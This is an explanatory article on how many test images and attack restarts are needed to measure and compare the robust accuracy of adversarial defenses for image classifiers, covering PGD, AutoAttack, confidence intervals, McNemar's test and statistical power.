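# How many test images and attack restarts it takes to rank adversarial defenses by robust accuracy

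## What is a robust-accuracy figure, and which errors does it carry?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-studied case, image classification, the attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labeled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000. Many of them propose defenses, usually ways of training a network to resist such changes. Researchers rank these defenses by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within set limits. Competing defenses often differ by less than one percentage point, so small errors in robust accuracy can change their ranking.

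The threat model is the set of limits on the attacker. In the most common one, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range, or eight steps up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets that most papers use, has 10,000 test images in ten classes such as deer, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers, and the permitted images fill a small box around the original. The size of the box is a convention, chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside it. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to such small changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

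If a network correctly labels nine of ten unaltered test images, its ordinary ("clean") accuracy is 90%. An attack then searches the box around each of the nine and finds a change that flips the label on four. The other five are still labeled correctly, so the measured robust accuracy is 50%. But if one of those five has an adversarial example in a corner of the box that the attack didn't search, the true robust accuracy on these ten images is 40%. With an ordinary network, an attack can't underestimate robust accuracy on the tested images, because each success produces an altered image that anyone can run through the network to check. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

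### Why an upper bound has to do

Finding the exact robust accuracy by trying every allowed image is infeasible. Each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take 17 whole-number settings, so the box around a single image holds about 10^3,780 different images.

Exact solvers use the structure of the network instead. Most networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once a solver has fixed which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check for adversarial examples. But *k* units allow up to 2^*k* on-off patterns, and a solver that treats every ReLU as an either-or may end up checking all of them, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a solver that delays splitting into cases for as long as possible. It could analyze the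 networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, which were about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the same approach to convolutional networks, the type used by most image classifiers. In the worst case the work still grows exponentially. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and that exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size.

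A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given image fools the network. The share of images with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. For one network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the proven lower bound is 93.32%. On CIFAR-10, the two bounds are usually too far apart to be useful, because the certified share tends to fall far below the true value unless certification was part of the training. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these defenses, reports only upper bounds.

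### How the attack searches

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is the strongest attack available to anyone who relies on gradients alone. It starts at a random point in the box. There it computes the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. For every pixel value the sign of the gradient shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would push the loss up, and the attack moves each value by a fixed step in that direction. If a value has left the box, the attack sets it back to the nearest permitted one, which is the "projection" in the name. Then it repeats the last two moves:

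x ← project( x + step × sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives typical CIFAR-10 settings as 40 steps of 2/255 each in a box of radius 8/255. Eight steps are enough to cross the box from one side to the other, so the attack has many steps left to change direction.

PGD climbs the loss from its starting point, and the loss has many separate peaks. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes random starts as a guard against getting stuck on a poor peak. A restart is another run on the same image from a new random point. Under the worst-case rule, the attack succeeds on an image if any run succeeds, so each restart can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. This differs from averaging over runs. When *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) switched from averages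 to three random starts per image, the attack's success rate rose.

The rule assumes a network that always gives the same answer to the same input. Some defenses add randomness to the network, so repeated attempts produce chance errors as well as real adversarial examples. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that such a classifier would probably reject even an untouched image at least once if run on it enough times. RobustBench excludes randomized networks, partly for this reason.

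No number of restarts can prove that an attack has found the highest possible loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient methods will not find much higher maxima, but conceded that isolated higher ones might exist.

PGD also depends on choices that the evaluator makes, above all the step size and the loss. To take those choices away, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test. They run in this order:

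1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss), one run of 100 iterations without restarts. Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum and a self-adjusting step. The step starts at twice the radius of the box and halves whenever progress stalls, after which the search resumes from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes, again with 100 iterations per run.
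3. FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes with 100 iterations each. It looks for the smallest change that alters the label, where PGD accepts any change inside the box.
4. Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries. It changes square patches at random and keeps what helps, and it needs only the network's output scores, no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than one in a hundred on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The AutoAttack software's documentation lists the budget given here. The paper's introduction gives five restarts for each of the three gradient-based attacks, but that figure belongs to an earlier configuration. Random starts also help FAB. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, offers them as an option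 because they widen the search, but the standard test uses its computing time on target classes instead.

### Four sources of error

Suppose a paper reports a robust accuracy of 57% for a new defense. Different test images, another random seed for the attack, a stronger attack or a second training run could each have changed that figure, and these sources of error have different remedies.

| Source of error | What causes it | Effect of more images | Effect of more restarts |
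|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The test used this draw of images and not another | Shrinks | None |
| Attack seed | Random starting points and random moves | Shrinks, as a share of all images | Shrinks in the long run |
| Overestimation | The attack misses adversarial examples that exist | None | Removes only the part due to unlucky starts |
| Training seed | Random initial weights and order of the training data | None | None |

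Robust accuracy has sampling error, as opinion polls do, because it is measured on a limited sample. One draw of 1,000 images may be a little easier than the next, so measured accuracy varies between draws. This spread shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. Restarts make the result for each image more reliable but don't change which images were drawn.

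The attack seed matters for images that the attack breaks in some runs but not others. An image that breaks in three runs out of ten may count as robust or broken depending on the seed, but much of this variation averages out over thousands of images. Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on a CIFAR-10 network and got a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points, or fewer than two images in 10,000. Adding restarts can make the result less stable at first. An image that breaks in one run out of a hundred will survive a single run under almost any seed. With 69 runs, it will break under about half of the seeds, and with several hundred, under nearly all of them.

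A small spread between seeds is no evidence that an attack is strong, because the attack has the same weaknesses with every seed. These weaknesses bias every robust-accuracy figure upward, and testing more images does not reduce the bias. In one case Croce and Hein found, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss alone gave a robust accuracy 89 percentage points above that of the most successful of the four attacks. They explain that such failures can arise when all of a network's output scores are multiplied by a large constant. The network's decisions stay the same, but the computed probability of the chosen class rounds to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move. Restarts help little because the gradient also vanishes at the new starting point. A loss that ignores the scale of the output scores does help, which is why the second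 part of AutoAttack uses one.

In other cases, restarts do find adversarial examples that a single run misses. On a network by Xiao and colleagues that uses a discontinuous activation function, running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the measured robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Overestimation varies widely between defenses, so it can change their ranking. In Croce and Hein's comparison, a network by Wang and Zhang had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, and an older one by Mądry's group had 47.04%. Under AutoAttack they scored 26.93% and 44.04%, which reversed their order. Some published figures in that comparison come from subsets of the test set or from slightly different networks, but neither difference could plausibly explain a 40-point drop.

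The errors are hard to tell apart when the drop in accuracy is smaller. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported a robust accuracy of 57.4% for their CIFAR-10 network. With 100 attack steps, it fell to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on a subset of 1,000 images and got 52.9%. The restarts may not explain the whole difference, because the images had changed too. AutoAttack later gave 54.92% on the full test set. The subset may have been harder than average, or the 1,000 restarts may have found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. To find out which, one would have to run both attacks on the same images.

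The training seed causes variation in the network itself rather than in the measurement. Training the same defense again from different initial weights produces another network with its own true robust accuracy. Even a perfect attack on unlimited images would give the true value for only one network, so estimating how much the value varies between networks requires training several.

### What the score is supposed to answer

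Sampling error is absent when the question is only how two networks compare on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, because the result doesn't have to extend to a wider set. If one network withstands the attack on 5,640 images and the other on 5,600, and the attack missed no image that could have been broken, the first network is better on this set by exactly 40 images. The remaining source of error is that the attack may have missed some breakable images, and missed more of them on one network than on the other.

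Researchers usually want to know how a defense performs on images that nobody has tested yet. Mądry and colleagues define their objective this way, as the expected worst-case loss over the whole distribution from which the images come. The 10,000 test images are then a sample, and a lead of 40 images might shrink or change sign on a new one. A claim about untested images is therefore more uncertain than a claim about these 10,000 alone. It also assumes that the test images resemble a random draw from the population of interest, which no formula can guarantee.

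A claim that one training method beats another is about the average over all the networks each method could have produced, and testing one network per method gives only a single observation of each. However many images and restarts the test uses, the two scores don't show how much two networks trained by the same method would differ. Most papers on defenses are meant to support such a claim, and so is RobustBench. Croce and colleagues state its goal as identifying "the most successful ideas in training robust models", but each entry on the leaderboard is the score of one trained network.

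## How precisely do 1,000 or 10,000 images fix one model's robust accuracy?

Suppose a network withstands a fixed attack on some share *p* of a very large pool of images like those in the test set. Testing it on *n* images drawn at random from the pool gives an estimate of *p*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats the questions in language-model tests as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population".

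Each image gives a yes-or-no result, which counts as 1 if the image survives and 0 if it breaks. The average result over the pool is *p*. A surviving image lies 1 − *p* above that average and turns up with probability *p*. A broken one lies *p* below it and turns up with probability 1 − *p*. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

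If the images are independent, their variances add up, so the number of survivors has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* turns it into a share and divides the variance by *n*². The square root of what remains is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In practice nobody knows *p*, so the evaluator puts the measured score in its place.

If the attack runs once on each image, this formula already includes the variation from random starting points, because each image still gives a yes-or-no outcome. That variation is a tiny part of the total. The standard error of a mid-range score on 10,000 images is about 0.5 percentage points, about thirty times the spread that Croce and colleagues found between AutoAttack seeds.

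With many images, the scores from repeated draws follow a bell curve, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The 95% interval is the measured score plus or minus that distance. If a hundred laboratories each drew fresh images and computed such an interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain *p*. That is different from a 95% probability that *p* lies in one particular interval, a common misreading according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result behind the bell curve.)

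For a network that scores 70%, the formula gives these values:

| Images | Standard error (points) | Half-width of the 95% interval (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.05 | 4.0 | 66.0% to 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 67.2% to 72.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 68.7% to 71.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 69.1% to 70.9% |

Because *n* sits under a square root, going from 1,000 to 4,000 images narrows the half-width only from 2.8 points to 1.4. To fix a score of 70% to within 0.1 points, an evaluator would need about 807,000 images, or eighty times the CIFAR-10 test set. (Comparing two networks on the same images cancels part of this error and needs a separate calculation.)

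The error is largest at 50%, where *p*(1 − *p*) reaches its maximum of 0.25. If 99% of the pool survives, the product is only 0.01, and nearly every draw of images gives about the same score. The error changes little near 50%. On 10,000 images, the half-width is 0.98 points at 50% and still 0.90 at 30% or 70%. For mid-range scores, the half-width is about 1/√*n*, or 1 point for 10,000 images, 3 for 1,000 and 10 for 100.

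Ordinary accuracy can be measured more precisely than robust accuracy because it is usually closer to 100%. For the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) gives a margin of error of about ±0.6 points at 90% accuracy and ±0.3 at 97%. With the same number of images, the margin for a robust accuracy of 57% is ±1 point.

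### Small test sets and scores near 0% or 100%

The plus-or-minus interval, also known as the Wald interval, has two weaknesses. It relies on the bell curve, which fits poorly when only a few images survive the attack or only a few break. It also computes the standard error from the measured score, which may itself be off. If no image survives, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying that no uncertainty remains.

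The Wilson interval avoids this by working backwards. For every candidate value of *p*, it takes the standard error which that value implies and checks whether the measured score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The values that pass form the interval. With *z* = 1.96 and a measured score *s*, its ends are

( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The midpoint of the Wilson interval lies slightly closer to 50% than the measured score. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, attributes the shift to adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes. These hardly matter among thousands of real ones. In Anglin's example of a classifier that finds 88% of the cases it should, the Wald interval on 30 cases runs from 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%. On 300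 cases, the corresponding ends of the two intervals differ by only half a point.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities rather than a normal approximation. Suppose an attack breaks all but 3 of 1,000 images, as might happen with an undefended network. The measured robust accuracy is 0.3%. The Wald interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, although accuracy can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 0.10% to 0.88%. The exact interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. Its lower end is the value of *p* at which three or more images would survive in only 2.5% of draws, and its upper end is the value at which three or fewer would survive in only 2.5%. The pool's true share could therefore be almost three times the measured one. If no image had survived, the Wilson interval would still have extended up to 0.38%.

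Recent guidance mostly favors the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On sets of 100 items, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For the three survivors, the Bayesian interval is 0.11% to 0.87%. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice, but it guarantees at least 95% coverage, and Recht and colleagues chose it because it is conservative.

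*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also use Wilson intervals for small sets or rates near zero. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) notes that proposed guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, and from the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals, but that such calls often don't recommend a method. Arawjo warns against using bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test results, for sets of fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software reports no statistics below 15 items.

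Miller, by contrast, recommends the bell curve, but assumes a large number of questions. The two sides disagree about smaller sets such as HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions that appears in one of Miller's worked tables. For robustness tests on 1,000 images or more, the choice of method makes little difference unless the score is close to 0% or 100%. At 70% on 1,000 images, the Wilson interval runs from 67.1% to 72.8%, within a tenth of a point of the interval in the table above.

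### When a random subset stands in for the full test set

Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often attack only a subset of the test images. The formula overstates the error when the subset is used to estimate the same attack's result on all 10,000 test images, because only the results on the remaining images are unknown.

The size of the reduction follows from a short argument. Let the full set hold *N* images with variance *V* = *p*(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is now the full-set score. Drawing without replacement makes the images slightly dependent, since each survivor drawn leaves fewer behind. Call the covariance between any two drawn images *C*. If the evaluator draws all *N* images, the total can't vary, so *NV* + *N*(*N* − 1)*C* = 0 and *C* = −*V*/(*N* − 1). For a subset of *n* images, the variance of the total is *nV* + *n*(*n* − 1)*C*, which works out at *nV*(*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1).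 The standard error therefore shrinks by the factor

√( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

The finite-population correction for 1,000 of 10,000 images is a factor of 0.95, which reduces the half-width at 70% robust accuracy only from 2.8 points to 2.7. For 5,000 images, the factor is 0.71 and the half-width falls from 1.3 points to 0.9.

The correction helps in comparing two scores for the pre-training network of Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, which scored 52.9% on an outside evaluator's 1,000 images and 54.92% under AutoAttack on all 10,000. The corrected standard error for a random subset of 1,000 images is 1.5 points, so the 2-point gap is about 1.35 standard errors. Random subsets miss the full-set score by at least that much about 18% of the time. If the evaluator drew the images at random, chance could explain the whole gap, although the 1,000 restarts may also have contributed.

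This reduction does not apply to claims about images outside the test set, because the full test set is itself a sample and adds its own error. At 70% robust accuracy, the subset's half-width around the full-set score is 2.7 points, and the full set's half-width around the population value is 0.9 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is 2.8 points. This is the plain binomial figure for 1,000 images, since the 9,000 images that nobody attacked add no information about the population.

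### Errors outside the formula

The interval covers only the share of images that this particular attack fails to break. A stronger attack can produce a robust accuracy far below the interval's lower end, as AutoAttack did on Wang and Zhang's network. Researchers have also counted several kinds of flaws in CIFAR-10's test images.

Some test images are near-copies of training images, so a network can classify them correctly from memory. In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a trained network to find each test image's closest match, then judged the pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with one inside the test set, together 3.25%. When they replaced these images, the ordinary error of six network designs rose by 0.41 points on average. Recht and colleagues counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose and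 found about 800 images, or 8%. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) puts the effect on ordinary accuracy at only about 0.6 points. The effect on robust accuracy could be larger, since there is more room for memorized images to do better than the rest.

Duplicates inside the test set also violate the independence assumption. Miller's correction for groups of related items roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. CIFAR-10 has too few duplicates to matter. Even if each of the 39 always had the same result as its twin, the standard error would grow by only 0.4%.

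Wrong labels lower the score, because a network that names the true class is counted as mistaken before any attack begins. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 275 CIFAR-10 test images as possibly mislabeled and showed each to five paid workers. For 54 images (0.54% of the test set), fewer than three workers agreed with the given label, and for 18 of those, a majority agreed on a different class. The count is a lower bound, since nobody checked the images that the algorithm didn't flag. CIFAR-10H collects about 51 human labels per test image. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that picking one of its annotators at random for each image gives a wrong label 5.1% of the time, though much of that is probably due to careless or uncertain annotators rather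 than bad labels in CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues confirmed a higher error rate of 5.83%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites a separate relabeling effort in which raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the images.

The attack can also change an image so much that people no longer recognize the original object. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and examined the 2,629 images on which it failed. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49%. That increase of nearly 6 points is more than six times the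 half-width of the sampling interval.

The 727 figure is less reliable than the counts of duplicates and wrong labels. It depends on the judgments of three raters, all from the team, who also misclassified some of the unaltered images. The team screened only the network's failures, so the screening could only raise its score. The altered images were also made for this one network, so another network would have its own set of invalid images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that also saw the attacker's target class in altered images, but there were only two such images.

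The last column puts these counts on one scale by showing the largest effect that removing the flawed images could have on the robust accuracy of a network that withstands the attack on 7,000 of 10,000 images. It assumes that the network withstood the attack on every duplicate and that every mislabeled or unrecognizable image counted as a failure.

| Flaw | Images in 10,000 | Percentage points | A score of 70% becomes |
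|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate in the training set, Barz and Denzler | 286 | 2.86 | 69.1% |
| Near-duplicate, Recht and colleagues | about 800 | about 8 | 67.4% |
| Wrong label, Northcutt and colleagues | at least 54 | at least 0.54 | 70.4% |
| Unrecognizable after the attack, Bartoldson and colleagues | 727 | 7.27 | 75.5% |

More images of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but not these shifts, nor the error from a mismatch between the test set and the images a claim is about. Recht and colleagues collected about 2,000 new images from the source of CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They chose that number to measure an ordinary accuracy of 90% to within about 1.3 points. All 30 classifiers they tested did worse on the new images, by 4 to 15 points, and typical networks fell from about 93% to 85%. The order of the classifiers changed little. They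 attribute the drop to a small, unidentified difference between the two sets of images.

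## How many images does it take to tell two defenses apart?

Suppose a network withstands an attack on 70.0% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a new defense withstands it on 70.5%. The 95% intervals, 69.1% to 70.9% and 69.6% to 71.4%, mostly overlap. The half-point gain could still be real, because comparing intervals is too strict a test, especially when both networks were tested on the same images.

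It is too strict even when each network has its own set of images. The intervals separate only when the scores differ by the sum of the two half-widths, here 1.8 points. Chance rarely makes one set unusually hard and the other unusually easy at the same time, so a smaller difference is already hard to explain by luck. The two errors are independent, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.458² + 0.456²) = 0.65 points

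A difference is significant at the 5% level if two equally robust networks would differ by at least that much in no more than 5% of draws. On the bell curve, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 1.27 points. The half-point gain is 0.77 standard errors, and two equally robust networks would differ by at least that much about 44% of the time.

Using the same images for both networks removes much of the remaining luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, that explanation is ruled out, so the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

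### Only the discordant images count

To use the pairing, an evaluator attacks both networks on every image and sorts the images into four groups. The attack searches separately for each network, so the altered images differ, but both start from the same photograph. The counts might look like this:

| | Old network withstands the attack | Old network fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New network withstands the attack** | 6,825 | *b* = 225 |
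| **New network fails** | *c* = 175 | 2,775 |

The difference between the two scores comes entirely from the 400 discordant images, on which one network withstands the attack and the other fails. It equals (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 50 images in 10,000. The 6,825 images that both networks get right add equally to both scores, and the 2,775 that both get wrong add to neither.

For the standard error, give each image +1 if only the new network withstands the attack, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Their squares are 1 for every discordant image and 0 for the rest, so the average square is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing it by *n* and taking the root gives

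standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

In the example, the subtracted term is 0.25, against a *b* + *c* of 400. It vanishes altogether under the hypothesis that the test examines, namely that the two networks are equally robust and the true average is zero. Without it, the standard error is √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. Dividing the difference by this standard error cancels *n*:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

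This is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Software often prints the square of *z*, which must exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. If the networks are equally robust, each discordant image is as likely to favor one as the other, so the formula can be derived from tosses of a fair coin. In 400 tosses, the number of heads minus tails has a standard deviation of √400 = 20, so a lead of 50 is 2.5 standard deviations.

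The same half-point gain can be significant or not, depending on how many images are discordant:

| Comparison | Discordant images | Standard error (points) | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent results | about 4,180 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Same images | 800 | 0.28 | 1.77 | 0.08 |
| Same images | 400 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.01 |

The *p* in the last column is the probability that two equally robust networks would differ by at least this much. In the first row, the two networks' results on an image are independent, so they would disagree on 70.5% × 30% + 29.5% × 70% = 41.8% of images, and pairing would gain nothing. In practice, some images are harder than others for almost any network, so the results are correlated. Miller expresses the gain from pairing in terms of this correlation, which is 0.81 with 800 discordant images and 0.90 with 400.

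Readers therefore can't judge a half-point gain from the two scores alone, but adding the share of images on which the networks agree is enough. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) shows that these three numbers determine all four cells of the table. Miller urges authors to publish the difference for each pair of models, with its standard error and the correlation.

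*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites earlier work by Dietterich that favored McNemar's test over the test for separate samples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) shows the practical difference in a comparison of ten safety filters on the same 1,445 prompts. The best filter classified 85.3% of prompts correctly (interval 83.4% to 87.1%) and the runner-up 82.8% (80.8% to 84.8%). The intervals overlap, yet McNemar's test gave *p* < 0.001, and the difference remained significant after correction for 45 pairwise comparisons. A lead of about 36 prompts can give *p* < 0.001 only if the two filters disagreed on no more than about 120 prompts. If their results had been independent, they would have disagreed on nearly 390.

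Intervals that don't overlap are still good evidence of a difference, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

### The sample size for a given difference

A test can miss a real difference between two defenses because of which images were sampled. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for power of at least 80%, the threshold that Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) use in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a study of language benchmarks.

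Let δ be the true difference between the two networks and *d* their disagreement rate, the share of images that are discordant. On *n* images, the expected lead is *n*δ and the expected number of discordant images is *nd*. McNemar's *z* therefore varies around

nδ / √(nd) = δ √(n/d)

with a standard deviation of about 1. For the result to be significant, *z* must exceed 1.96. A value drawn from a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the center 80% of the time. The center must therefore be at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting δ√(*n*/*d*) equal to 2.80 and solving for *n* gives

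n ≈ 7.85 d / δ²

| True difference | Images needed if *d* = 5% | Images needed if *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 392,500 | 785,000 |
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| 1 point | 3,925 | 7,850 |

The CIFAR-10 test set is large enough to detect a one-point difference at either disagreement rate, but too small to detect a half-point difference. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points at a disagreement rate of 10% would take 78 test sets of that size. With a difference that small, the discordant images split 50.5% to 49.5%, and it takes 78,500 of them to detect that split with 80% power.

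Solving for δ instead gives the smallest difference that is reliably detectable with *n* images, 2.80√(*d*/*n*). With 10,000 images, it is 0.63 points at a disagreement rate of 5% and 0.89 points at 10%. With 1,000 images, it is 2.0 and 2.8 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about long videos, uses the same formula. Because the detectable difference shrinks as *d* falls, a smaller gain can be better evidence than a larger one. In that study, a gain of 3.0 points from one kind of change was more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from another on the same number of questions, because the first kind altered fewer answers.

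A planner needs to know *d* before running the test, and Card and colleagues suggest measuring it on validation data, which is set aside during development. For systems on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, agreement rates on the validation and test sets had a correlation of 0.99. The equivalent for a robustness test is to attack both networks on a few hundred images that are used in neither training nor the final test. Card and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't rely on the bell curve. The planner simulates many test sets with the assumed *d* and δ, runs McNemar's test on each, and counts how often the result is significant in the right direction.

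They applied these ideas to GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. On MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, a new system would have needed to beat the best existing one by about 1.62 points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the papers they surveyed claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points. On SST-2, with 1,821 items, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. They estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power.

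Low power also distorts the differences that reach significance. Suppose the new defense is 0.5 points better and the two networks disagree on 8% of images. On 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.28 points, and a lead must exceed 0.55 points to be significant. That happens in about 42% of draws, and every one of those leads is larger than the true one. Their average is about 0.76 points, roughly 1.5 times the true gain. If authors publish only significant gains, the published gains will be inflated. Card and colleagues warn of this effect, and of the rarer case in which a significant result has the wrong sign.

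### The six-image floor

The formula for *z* relies on the bell curve, so the warning about small samples from Bowyer and colleagues applies to the number of discordant images, which may be small even in a large test. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) sets a minimum of 25 discordant cases for the bell-curve version. With fewer, an evaluator can use the exact form of McNemar's test, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly.

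The strongest possible result is that every discordant image favors the same network. With *m* discordant images, a fair coin gives *m* heads with probability (1/2)^*m*, and *m* tails with the same probability. The two-sided *p* is therefore

p = 2 × (1/2)^m

If all the discordant images favor the same defense, five give *p* = 0.0625 and six give *p* = 0.031, so at least six are needed for significance at the 5% level. With more than six discordant images, the required lead is at least seven. A split of four to none would be significant under the bell-curve formula, since 4/√4 = 2.0, but its exact *p* is 0.125. Some statisticians prefer the mid-*p* test, a less strict variant that counts the observed split at half its probability. Under that test, five to none is significant.

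| Discordant images | Narrowest significant split (exact test) | Lead | Lead on 1,000 images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 22 | 2.2 |

Under the exact test, the gap between any two networks must be at least 0.6 points to be significant on 1,000 images. The minimum is 1.2 points on 500 images and 0.06 on 10,000. A reader can check any published pair of scores against these minimums without seeing the results for individual images.

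Most pairs of defenses need far more than the minimum of six discordant images. A six-to-nothing result on 1,000 images requires two networks that disagree on only 0.6% of them. It is also a poor basis for planning, because one more discordant image favoring the other side would make the result non-significant. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, calculates the power of the exact test. If three-quarters of the discordant cases favor one side, an evaluator needs about 30 of them for 80% power. On 1,000 images, that means a disagreement rate of 3% and a difference of 1.5 points. The sample-size formula gives almost the same answer for those values, 1,047 images. *Qistas* originally used 30 pairs of prompts to test whether a model refuses one group's requests more often, and raised that to 50 after the calculation. Even with 50, 60% of the pairs would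 have to be discordant to yield 30 cases.

### How often do robust classifiers disagree?

The best available evidence on robust classifiers comes from Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked each of 17 published CIFAR-10 defenses with Auto-PGD, using a loss based on differences between logits. All 17 networks withstood the attack on 3,319 of the 10,000 test images, and all 17 failed on 2,471. On the other 4,210 images, some networks withstood the attack and others failed.

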